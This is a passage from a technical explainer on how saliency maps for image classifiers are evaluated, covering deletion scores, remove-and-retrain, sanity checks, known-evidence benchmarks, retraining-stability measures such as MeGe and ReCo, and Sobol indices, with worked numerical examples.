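Both scores depend on the assumption that confidence changes because information has been removed or restored. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show that this can be badly wrong. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

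Deletion tests can give a biased comparison between maps, because removing scattered specks and removing one compact patch produce different kinds of unfamiliar image. One map may therefore get a better score without having found more important pixels. If the deletion test and the occlusion method both replace pixels with black, the test also can't detect that the occlusion map has missed a black object.

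Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. A transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches, which makes a cleaner kind of removal possible. In attention masking, the tester blocks a patch from the network's attention calculations, so nothing has to take its place. These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

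| Order of removal | Black | Lowest intensity in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell of a feature map separately, and gradient attention rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers. HiResCAM looks no better than a random order with black patches, but clearly better with attention masking. The top two methods also swap ranks between columns, but the differences in their scores are smaller than the uncertainty. The stronger finding is that black patches, whose value lay outside the range of the real scans, almost eliminated the differences between good and random maps.

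Poolpol and colleagues found another unfairness in the usual comparisons. Maps drawn from attention weights alone are the same for every class, but Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for the last layer's attention weights. Much of its advantage had come from its maps being specific to a class. The study used one network with an accuracy of only 57 per cent, so its ranking of methods may not apply to other networks. A weak model can still have a faithful map, though, and the warning about replacement values doesn't depend on accuracy.

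Attention masking should also work for vision-language models that process an image as patches. A tester would have to choose which word of the model's answer the map is meant to explain.

### Scores that disagree

Deletion uses only the order of the pixels. A score called μFidelity uses their values as well. The tester hides many random sets $R$ of pixels, all of the same size, and correlates the total importance of each set with the fall in the class score:

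$$\mu F = \operatorname{corr}_R\Big(\sum_{i \in R}\phi_i,\; S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } R \text{ hidden})\Big)$$

A μFidelity of 1 is best. The formula assumes that importance adds up, which fails when one region can substitute for another, and the problems of the baseline also affect it. Infidelity, a related metric, is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual change. Doubling every value on a map changes infidelity but not μFidelity.

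Robustness-$S_r$ avoids the baseline. Let $S_r$ be the $r$ highest-scoring pixels. The tester looks for the smallest change to those pixels alone that makes the model predict another class:

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that the prediction for } x+\delta \text{ is not } c, \text{ and } \delta_i = 0 \text{ for } i \notin S_r$$

A small value is good, since a slight change to important pixels should be enough to alter the prediction. This assumes that the pixels an attacker can most easily use to fool the model are also the ones it uses for ordinary predictions. A search algorithm may also miss the smallest change.

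Two reasonable measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the dog photograph, which scores 0.9 as long as either ear is visible and 0.3 when both are covered, gets that 0.3 from the dog's body. One explanation selects the left ear and another selects the body. Sufficiency is the fall in the score when only the selected region remains, so lower is better. The ear alone scores 0.6, a fall of 0.3, and the body alone scores 0.3, a fall of 0.6, so the ear ranks higher. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the selected region is removed, so higher is better. Removing the ear leaves the score at 0.9 because the other ear is still there, and removing the body lowers it by 0.3, so the body ranks higher.

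Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They trace the disagreement to the idea of faithfulness itself, because "accurately reflects the model's behaviour" does not specify which altered inputs to compare, which responses count in an explanation's favour or how to combine the results. They argue that the purpose of the explanation has to settle these choices. For example, an engineer who wants to know whether the prediction would stay the same without a watermark needs something like comprehensiveness, while someone who wants to know whether a region is enough by itself to produce the prediction needs sufficiency.

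This explains the ear and the body well, but not every conflict between scores. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish open choices from measurement errors, and the compressed scores from black patches in the MRI study look like an error whatever the purpose.

Attribution methods also disagree with one another. In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad compared maps of one classifier on a standard set of photographs, and the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME was often below 0.4. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. Somani and Prasad treat agreement between methods as a sign of stability, not as proof that the maps are right. Methods can agree because they share a flaw, such as giving every black pixel a score of zero.

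### Removal followed by retraining

Hooker and colleagues designed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem of unfamiliar images. The saliency method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The tester then replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

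They applied ROAR to 18 methods on three photo datasets, training five networks for every setting. Two controls, a random ranking and an edge filter, did not depend on the model. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values on the way back through the network) did no better than the random ranking. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. Two variants, one that squares the maps before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

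An experiment on an artificial dataset showed why retraining the model can help. Only 4 of the 16 inputs carried information, and the researchers removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until 75 per cent of the inputs were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

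But the retrained network is not the one that the map explains. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR is therefore more an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves only by the snow, and a faithful map ranks the snow first. Once the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the animal instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the related limit that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature has been removed.

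A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue to the correct class, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. For example, if a map traces a dog precisely, deleting the pixels it ranks highest leaves a dog-shaped hole.

ROAR also seems to reward blur. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that, on small photographs, Grad-CAM scored slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own, more detailed method. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smoothness was responsible, and when they blurred their own maps, the difference disappeared. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and ROAD, a related test that replaces the removed pixels with more plausible values. This is probably because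 neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so a network can recover scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but cannot recover a large missing patch this way. A good ROAR score may therefore reflect this similarity between neighbouring pixels as much as the evidence the model used.

### Randomising the model

Another approach is to change the model instead of the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the map at each step. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes in these tests, it can't depend much on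 what the model has learned.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps are sharp and look convincing, but they also closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were kept, the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost at once, a change that is hidden when maps are drawn with absolute values. Outlines can persist because, with a black baseline, both methods give black pixels a score of zero whatever the weights are. The shape of a white digit on a black background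 therefore remains visible.

Whether a method passes also depends on the images and the measure of similarity. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeats the weight test on images that contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed, as it did on the chest X-rays, where Arun and colleagues required a map to change at least as much as maps differ between patients. It still fails on ordinary photographs, so methods can't be classed as good or bad for all images and measures.

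The check also works on transformers. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. Randomising the weights changed the maps considerably, though they stayed more similar to the originals by one measure of correlation than by another.

Passing both tests is only weak evidence that a map reflects the model. A procedure that used the network's weights to generate random speckle would pass, because changing the weights would change the speckle. Grad-CAM also passes both tests, yet it can highlight parts of an image that the model has no access to.

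### Models with known evidence

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, demonstrated this with a network whose output could not be affected by the bottom 54 of an image's 224 rows of pixels. They permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower part of the last feature maps to the rest of the network. The network still ranked the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4 per cent for an unmasked version.

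They then made pictures with one object in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind strip. The part of Grad-CAM's map inside the strip had, on average, 22 to 23 per cent of the magnitude of the whole map. Six of the seven other methods also highlighted the strip, and the figure for one of them, EigenCAM, was above 50 per cent. The figure for the seventh, HiResCAM, was exactly zero.

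This happens because Grad-CAM uses a single weight for each feature map. If a feature is useful in the upper half of the image, its weight is positive, and the map lights up wherever the feature occurs, including places that the later layers do not use. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by that cell's own derivative, which is zero in the blind strip. The two methods give the same map when the derivative is the same in every cell, as it is in networks with the simple ending that CAM requires. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove a related upper bound on Grad-CAM's error in predicting small changes in the class score, which is lowest when the derivatives are uniform across the cells.

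Yet on the breast MRI scans, Grad-CAM had a much better deletion score than HiResCAM (0.336 against 0.417, where lower is better). The results are compatible, because that network had no blind strip and a flaw that matters in one architecture may do little harm in another. They show that a method can get a good deletion score and still make a definite error.

A benchmark called DiFull applies the same idea to many methods. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid and gave each its own connection to the output, so that no photograph could affect another's score. Any importance a map assigns outside the cell being scored must therefore be wrong. When they put the same class in two opposite corners, Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could have influenced the score.

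Gradient methods did almost perfectly on DiFull, which was easy for them because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. When Rao and colleagues reconnected the grid, the same methods spread positive scores over the other photographs nearly as often as over the right one. This result is harder to interpret, because a connected network may really use a similar dog in another cell. Rao and colleagues also found that integrated gradients localised about as well as Grad-CAM when they applied both to the last layer. Part of Grad-CAM's apparent superiority comes from explaining only the end of the network, which is easier.

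DiFull can't measure how a map distributes importance within the correct cell. Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring this with a benchmark called SMERF. Its images are 64 pixels wide and contain up to three white objects on a black background: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The researchers label the images by a chosen rule, train a network, and check that it follows the rule on new images of every combination, so they know which objects matter. A map succeeds if more than half of its total importance falls on those objects.

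When the rule involved one object, most of the ten methods did reasonably well on average. The exceptions included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation. The black background may have helped the methods that give black pixels a score of zero. When the researchers replaced that background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method scored far below the threshold in some cases, even with simple rules.

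Rules with several objects were harder. One rule used the small box if the large box was present, and the letter otherwise. All methods failed on images with the large box, with or without the small one. Integrated gradients, among the best performers overall, tended to highlight every object under every rule, so a user couldn't work out the rule from the maps. These are toy images, but a method that fails on three white shapes is unlikely to do better on images from a hospital or a road.

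Researchers can also train a network for real photographs to follow a hidden rule, called a trojan, such as assigning any image with a certain small patch to a chosen class. A faithful map of such a prediction should highlight the patch. Casper and colleagues (2023) tested 16 methods this way and measured the average distance between each map and a mask of the patch. Most methods usually came closer to the mask than an edge detector did, but only occlusion consistently came closer than a blank map.

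That comparison is strict, because a map can clearly show where the patch is and still have a higher error than the blank map. If the patch covers 2 per cent of the image, the blank map has an average error of 0.02. A map that scores the patch at 1 and everything else at 0.03 has an average error of 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.029.

### Content

A map could score perfectly on these measures and still not show what the model responds to. The stripe and brightness models share one such map. Deleting pixels in the map's order of importance, with a black baseline, lowers either model's output from 1 to 0.5 to 0, where it stays. Insertion reverses the sequence. For every set of hidden pixels, the fall in output equals the sum of their scores on the map, so μFidelity is 1 and infidelity is 0. The map is exactly right about what happens when pixels turn black, but a user can't tell from it which of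 the two models produced it.

Benchmarks with known evidence have the same gap, because they specify only where the evidence is. Two networks trained on SMERF's images might both rely on the letter, one recognising B by its straight left edge and the other by its two enclosed holes. The benchmark would count the letter as the correct answer for both, and would pass any map that put most of its importance there.

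## What does it mean if a map survives retraining?

Retraining stability is how little the saliency map for an image changes when someone retrains the model on slightly different data. Engineers often retrain a network when new photographs arrive or when they change a setting. The new network may be just as accurate as the old one, yet its map for the same photograph of a dog may highlight the lawn instead of the dog's face. An engineer who had approved the old network because of its maps would then have to review the new network's maps.

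Input stability is how little a map changes when the image changes slightly and the model stays the same. The literature often uses "stability" for both this and stability under retraining, but a map can have one without the other. For example, SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image, which makes its maps less sensitive to noise, but two networks from separate training runs can still get quite different SmoothGrad maps.

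### Small changes to the image

A common measure of input stability, which Fel's thesis sets out, divides the change in the map by the change in the image. It takes the worst case among all images $z$ within a distance $r$ of the original:

$$\max_{\|x - z\| \le r} \frac{\|M(x) - M(z)\|}{\|x - z\|}$$

A low value is good, but the value can be very high even when every map is correct. For example, suppose a model takes two pixels as input and outputs the larger value. For the image (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.51 and the gradient map is (1, 0). Changing each pixel by 0.01 to get (0.50, 0.51) leaves the output at 0.51 but flips the map to (0, 1). The image changes by about 0.014 and the map by about 1.4, a ratio of 100. Swapping two pixel values that are closer together gives an even higher ratio.

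Attackers can search for similar changes in real networks. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou altered photographs too slightly for people to notice. The predicted class stayed the same, but several common methods, including integrated gradients, produced very different maps. This is a good reason not to rely on a map when someone else controls the image and has an interest in the result, but it doesn't prove that the original map was wrong. In the two-pixel model, both maps correctly identify the pixel that sets the output.

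How a network is trained also affects input stability. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) examines adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. This typically made maps sparser and more stable under small changes to the input, but it could worsen a second kind of stability, so that maps changed noticeably even though the prediction stayed the same. Adding a step that smooths the network's feature maps reduced this problem. In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) got more stable Grad-CAM maps from networks trained to give images of the same class similar internal representations.

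*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) points out that many stability scores don't check whether the prediction stayed the same. If noise changes the prediction from "dog" to "cat", a change in the map may be appropriate. Counting that change as instability blames the attribution method for the model's sensitivity.

### COSE

A score called COSE, from Daroya, Sun and Maji, in *COSE*, treats the two cases separately. The tester flips, rotates, blurs or brightens each image and runs the model again. Consistency is the average similarity between the old and new maps when the prediction has not changed. For a flip or a rotation, the tester first reverses the change on the new map so that the two line up. Sensitivity is the average dissimilarity when the prediction has changed, either because of the altered image or because the tester has swapped in an earlier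 version of the network, saved during training. With consistency $c$ and sensitivity $s$, the score is

$$\mathrm{COSE} = 100 \cdot \frac{2cs}{c + s}$$

A saliency method that returned the same uniform grey map for every image and model would have perfect consistency, so it would rank first on a test of input stability alone. Its sensitivity and COSE would both be 0.

Daroya and colleagues tested seven methods on eight kinds of network and five datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest average score, 64.66, but integrated gradients was close behind at 61.33, and SmoothGrad averaged 57.94. The ranking depended on the task. For one convolutional network trained to tell 200 bird species apart, Grad-CAM scored 44.01 and integrated gradients scored 60.05. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's large highlighted areas hide the small differences that distinguish similar birds.

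COSE assumes that a new prediction calls for a new map, which isn't always true. A network's prediction might change from "kit fox" to "red fox" because it responds differently to the fur on the same face. A faithful map could then stay the same, and COSE would give it a lower score. COSE also ignores changes in the model that leave the prediction the same. For example, a network might predict "wolf" throughout training but switch from relying on the animal to relying on the snow.

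### Five networks and one photograph

Two measures of retraining stability, MeGe and ReCo, are based on an idea from learning theory called algorithmic stability. A learning procedure is algorithmically stable if removing any one training example hardly changes its predictions, which suggests that it has learned general rules rather than memorised examples. *Representativity & Consistency Measures for Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Fel and Vigouroux, 2020) applies the same reasoning to saliency maps, and a later version appeared as *How Good Is Your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2022). If the map for a photograph of a panda highlights the dark patches around its eyes because the network has learned something general about pandas, the map from a network trained without that photograph should highlight them too.

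Leaving out one photograph at a time would mean training thousands of networks, so Fel and Vigouroux leave out a fifth of the data at a time. They divide the dataset into five equal parts, called folds, and train five networks of the same design, each on four folds. Any two networks were therefore trained on three of the same folds. The networks should also be about equally accurate.

Suppose the panda photograph is in fold 1, so every network except network 1 trained on it. The researchers make a map of the panda for each of the five networks, then measure the distance between network 1's map and each of the other four. They don't compare two networks that both trained on the photograph, because those networks might produce similar maps just from having memorised it.

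Fel and Vigouroux sort the distances into two sets. If both networks classify the photograph correctly, the distance goes into $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, where small values are good. If only one is correct, it goes into $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$, where large values are good, because they hold that the same explanation should not justify two contradictory answers. They discard the distance if both networks are wrong.

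MeGe, short for mean generalisability, uses only the first set:

$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{mean of } \mathcal{S}^{=}}$$

It equals 1 if retraining never changes the map. ReCo, short for relative consistency, measures how well a threshold $\lambda$ can separate the two sets. Of the distances at or below the threshold, let $a$ come from $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ and $b$ from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$. Let $a'$ and $b'$ be the corresponding numbers above it. The formula is

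$$\mathrm{ReCo} = \max_{\lambda}\; \mathrm{TPR}(\lambda) + \mathrm{TNR}(\lambda) - 1$$

$$\mathrm{TPR}(\lambda) = \frac{a}{a + b}, \qquad \mathrm{TNR}(\lambda) = \frac{b'}{a' + b'}$$

Suppose $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ contains 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ contains 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. The mean of $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ is 0.3, so MeGe is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. For ReCo, the best threshold is 0.6. Five distances are at or below it, four of them from $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, so TPR is 0.8. Both distances above it come from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$, so TNR is 1, and ReCo is 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8.

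### Problems with the formulas

The formulas for TPR and TNR define what statisticians call predictive values, although the names stand for true positive rate and true negative rate. The TPR formula gives the share of the distances below the threshold that come from $\mathcal{S}^{=}$, whereas a true positive rate would be the share of $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ that lies below the threshold. Predictive values depend on the relative sizes of the two sets, and more accurate networks put more pairs into $\mathcal{S}^{=}$.

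In the example, suppose each distance in $\mathcal{S}^{=}$ occurs ten times and $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$ is unchanged. The maps are no more consistent, but ReCo rises from 0.8 to 40/41, or 0.98. With true rates, the score would be 0.75 in both cases. Fel's thesis presents ReCo as independent of the networks' accuracy, which doesn't hold for the formula as printed.

One extreme distance can also raise the score a lot. If the threshold is 0.7, the only distance above it is 0.8, which comes from $\mathcal{S}^{\neq}$, so TNR is 1. TPR is 4/6, so ReCo is at least 0.67 whatever the order of the other six distances.

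For both measures, Fel and Vigouroux define the distance between two maps as $d = 1 - |\rho|$, where $\rho$ is their rank correlation. Because of the absolute value, a map and its exact reverse have a distance of 0. If one network's map ranked the panda's eyes highest and the bamboo lowest, and another's had the opposite order, the two maps would count as identical under MeGe. Exact reversals are probably rare among networks trained for the same task, but a correlation of −0.3 also gives the same distance as one of 0.3. Fel and Vigouroux tested this distance by moving a bright spot across an image and by adding noise, but neither test included a reversed map.

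Taking the absolute value of the correlation also gives coarse maps a small advantage. Two unrelated maps on a 4 by 4 grid have an average absolute correlation of about 0.2, while two unrelated maps of 1,024 pixels average below 0.03.

Some of the published MeGe values are also impossible under this definition. The distance can't exceed 1, so MeGe can't fall below 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. Yet the results include 0.36 for SmoothGrad on ImageNet and 0.45 for the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-pixel photographs in ten classes. A MeGe of 0.36 would require an average distance of almost 1.8.

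Without the absolute value, distances could reach 2, but an average of 1.8 would mean that maps from similar networks were almost reversed, which is not believable. The lowest possible MeGe would also be 0.33, yet the reported value for the plain gradient is 0.30 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. The paper's appendix and Fel's thesis give the same distance and don't resolve the conflict. The software library Xplique includes MeGe, but deel-ai's *API* page lists it without documentation.

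The published values must therefore come from another distance or another scale, or contain an error. Values within a table can still be compared if they were all computed in the same way, but they can't be reliably converted into rank correlations. The conflict may matter less for ReCo, which depends only on the order of the distances, so rescaling them would not change it.

### Degraded networks

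Fel and Vigouroux first checked whether the scores, MeGe and ReCo, fall when the networks get worse. They tested 175 networks, damaging some by adding random noise to 5, 10 or 30 per cent of the weights and training others on data with 5, 10 or 30 per cent of the labels wrong. For every attribution method, both scores tended to fall as the share of noisy weights or wrong labels increased.

This check is necessary, as Fel's thesis says, but not sufficient. Part of the fall may occur whether or not the original maps reflected general rules. If each of the five networks receives its own random noise, the networks become less alike, so their maps will differ more.

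They ran the same experiment with μFidelity, the correlation between the importance a map gives to hidden pixels and the drop in the class score when those pixels are hidden. On ImageNet it barely changed, even for badly damaged networks. A faithfulness score should behave this way because it compares a map with the network as it is. If a damaged network relies on a meaningless patch of background, a map that highlights the patch is faithful. A high faithfulness score is therefore not evidence that the network has learned anything sensible.

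Fel and Vigouroux suggest choosing an attribution method by faithfulness first and by MeGe and ReCo second. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM and RISE had similar μFidelity (0.69 and 0.67), but RISE had the better ReCo (0.59 against 0.35), so they preferred RISE. On CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM had the better ReCo (0.64 against 0.52). They accept that the choice depends on the network and the dataset.

They also warn that gradient times input and integrated gradients get inflated MeGe scores. Both methods multiply by the image's pixel values, which are the same for every network. On Fashion-MNIST, where the background is black, both scored 0.90, while the plain gradient scored 0.30. Much of that apparent stability comes from the image, so it would remain however much the network was retrained.

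### Networks with limited steepness

The largest improvement came from changing the networks, not the attribution method. A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le \|x - z\| \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } z$$

Fel and Vigouroux trained 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 and compared their maps with those of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network. Accuracy was similar, at about 78 per cent, but ReCo was very different:

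| Attribution method | ReCo, ResNet-18 | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Plain gradient | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that uses higher derivatives to weight the feature maps. In histograms, the two sets of distances were more clearly separated for the 1-Lipschitz networks, so the flaws in the formula are unlikely to be the only reason for the higher ReCo scores.

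It is less clear whether the Lipschitz limit caused the improvement. The 1-Lipschitz networks had three convolutional layers, far fewer than ResNet-18, so they differed from it in design as well as steepness. A fairer test would compare networks of the same design with and without the limit.

The limit alone doesn't guarantee stable gradient maps either. The two-pixel model that outputs the larger pixel is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient map can flip after a tiny change to the input. Preventing this would also require a limit on how quickly the gradient can change.

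The fall for Grad-CAM++ shows why any claim that a network's explanations are stable should name the attribution method. A position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, makes the same point by comparing three chest X-ray networks, all almost perfect at their task. InceptionV3 was the most stable under LayerCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, but DenseNet201 was the most stable under Grad-CAM++, which gave InceptionV3 a score 17.3 per cent lower than LayerCAM did. An engineer who tested with only one method could pick the wrong network.

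### Same pixels, different features

Fel and Vigouroux compare maps only for the same photograph. As Fel explains in a thesis, maps of two photographs that show a dog in different places will differ even if the network uses the same feature in both. Fel also acknowledges there that two maps can look alike when the same pixel locations drive the decisions through different visual features. Fel raises this as a problem for comparing different photographs, but it remains when both maps are of the same photograph.

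Stability under retraining can mislead because a map can stay the same even when retraining changes the property that the model responds to. Suppose one training run produces the stripe detector and the next produces the brightness meter. Their occlusion maps for the image with the white left column are identical, so the distance between them is 0 and the map counts as perfectly stable on this image.

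The same gap undermines the reasoning behind ReCo. Two networks can both use a fox's ears, respond to different aspects of their shape and give different answers. Similar maps would then be correct, but ReCo would count them as an inconsistency. The rule that one explanation can't justify two contradictory answers applies to a complete explanation, but a saliency map shows only where the evidence is.

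Stable maps can also point to bad evidence. If every photograph of a wolf has snow in it, all five folds contain snowy wolves, and all five networks may learn to rely on the snow, so their maps would agree and MeGe would be high. This agreement makes it less likely that the reliance on snow was an accident of one training run, so collecting new photographs is a better remedy than retraining on the same ones. But maps from a procedure that ignores the network, such as an edge detector, will agree perfectly and provide no evidence about any of the networks, so a stability score is useful only for a method that has already passed a test of faithfulness.

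### When the maps change

A map that changes after retraining may be correct both times, because when two inputs are correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones, as in *The Attribution Impossibility*. For this reason, Arrighi and colleagues decided not to score agreement between models. They cite evidence that networks trained on the same data very often learn different features, which is called the Rashomon effect.

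Other recent work measures the variation. Bensmail (2025), in *EvoXplain*, uses the stability of explanations to test whether training runs that reach the same high accuracy also rely on the same mechanism. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, study how much explanations depend on the randomness in training. They recommend a correlation score with a confidence interval for comparing many designs, and box plots for examining one model. MeGe and ReCo don't isolate this randomness. Their formal definition assumes that the same data always produce the same network, but training usually starts from random weights, so part of a distance may come from the random start and not from the missing fold. Training several networks on identical data with different starts would show how large that part is.

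Engineers who need a conclusion that holds beyond one training run may do better averaging over many images than relying on a single map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) looks for shortcuts by measuring how the importance of image regions correlates between models. The paper acknowledges that individual maps vary with the random start, but its correlations stayed largely stable across repeated training of two standard networks. Such a correlation could support a claim like "networks trained on these scans tend to rely on the lower left corner", but someone would still have to find out what is in that corner.

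## What do Sobol indices say about image regions?

Sobol indices are a way of making a saliency map, whereas MeGe and ReCo grade maps made by other attribution methods. The user masks all the regions of an image at once, each to a random degree, runs the model on many of these masked versions, and calculates what share of the variation in the class score is due to each region. That share is the region's Sobol index. Physicists and economists were already using these indices, named after Ilya Sobol, to find which inputs most influence a system's output. *Look at the Variance!* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) adapted them to image classifiers.

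### Shares of the variance

The user lays a grid over the image and draws a random mask value $M_i$ between 0 and 1 for each square. A value of 1 leaves the square as it is, a value of 0 replaces it with the baseline $\mu$, and anything in between blends the two:

$$x_M = x \odot M + (1 - M)\,\mu$$

With a black baseline, a mask value of 0.3 dims a square to 30 per cent of its brightness. Let $f(M)$ be the class score of the masked image. The first step is to write this score as an average plus the effects of single squares, of pairs, and so on up to all $d$ squares together:

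$$f(M) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(M_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(M_i, M_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(M_1, \dots, M_d)$$

Here $f_0$ is the average score over all masks. The effect of one square, $f_i(M_i) = \mathbb{E}[f(M) \mid M_i] - f_0$, is how far the average moves when that square's mask value is fixed. The effect of a pair, $f_{ij}$, is how far the average moves when both values are fixed, minus the two single effects. Larger groups follow the same pattern. Because the mask values are independent of one another, these terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the score:

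$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1\dots d}$$

Dividing each term by $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ gives the Sobol indices, which sum to 1. There are $2^d - 1$ of them, far too many to draw, so a map shows one of two summaries. The first-order index $S_i$ is the share due to square $i$ alone. The total index $T_i$ also includes every interaction that square $i$ takes part in:

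$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid M_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the mask values except that of square $i$. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) explains the total index as the fraction of the variance that would remain if every other input could be fixed. If $S_i$ and $T_i$ are equal, the square acts alone. If $T_i$ is much larger, its effect depends on what is visible elsewhere.

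The smallest case with an interaction has two squares and a model whose score is the product of their mask values, $f = M_1M_2$, with each value uniform between 0 and 1. The average score is 1/4. Fixing $M_1$ changes the average to $M_1/2$, so $f_1 = (M_1 - 1/2)/2$. A uniform variable has a variance of 1/12, so $V_1$ is 1/4 × 1/12 = 3/144, and $V_2$ is the same. The remaining term is $f_{12} = (M_1 - 1/2)(M_2 - 1/2)$, with a variance of 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/144. The total variance is 7/144. Each square has a first-order index of 3/7, their interaction accounts for 1/7 of the variance, and each total index is 3/7 + 1/7 = 4/7. The two total indices sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

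Total indices also handle the case of the dog's two ears, where the score is 0.9 as long as either ear is visible and 0.3 when both are covered. Occluding one ear at a time gave each an importance of 0. If the user instead shows or hides each ear completely, with equal probability, the score has a variance of 0.0675. The score averages 0.9 when the left ear is visible and 0.6 when it is hidden, and those two averages have a variance of 0.0225. Each ear therefore has a first-order index of 1/3, and the interaction adds another 1/3, so each ear's total index is 2/3.

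### The stripe and brightness models again

In the stripe and brightness example, let each of the four pixels be a square of the grid. With a black baseline, masking turns the image into

$$x_M = \begin{pmatrix} M_{11} & 0 \\ M_{21} & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

because the right column is black whatever its mask values are. Model A, the stripe detector, outputs $(M_{11} + M_{21})/2$, and so does model B, the brightness meter. Each white pixel causes half of the variance, there is no interaction, and the map for both models is

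$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This is the same map that occlusion produced. With a white baseline, occlusion gave the two models different maps, but the Sobol indices are 0 on the left and 0.5 on the right for both. In a weighted sum, pixel $i$ contributes a variance proportional to $w_i^2(x_i - \mu_i)^2$. A and B differ only in the sign of the weights in the right column, and squaring removes that sign, so their Sobol maps are identical with every baseline.

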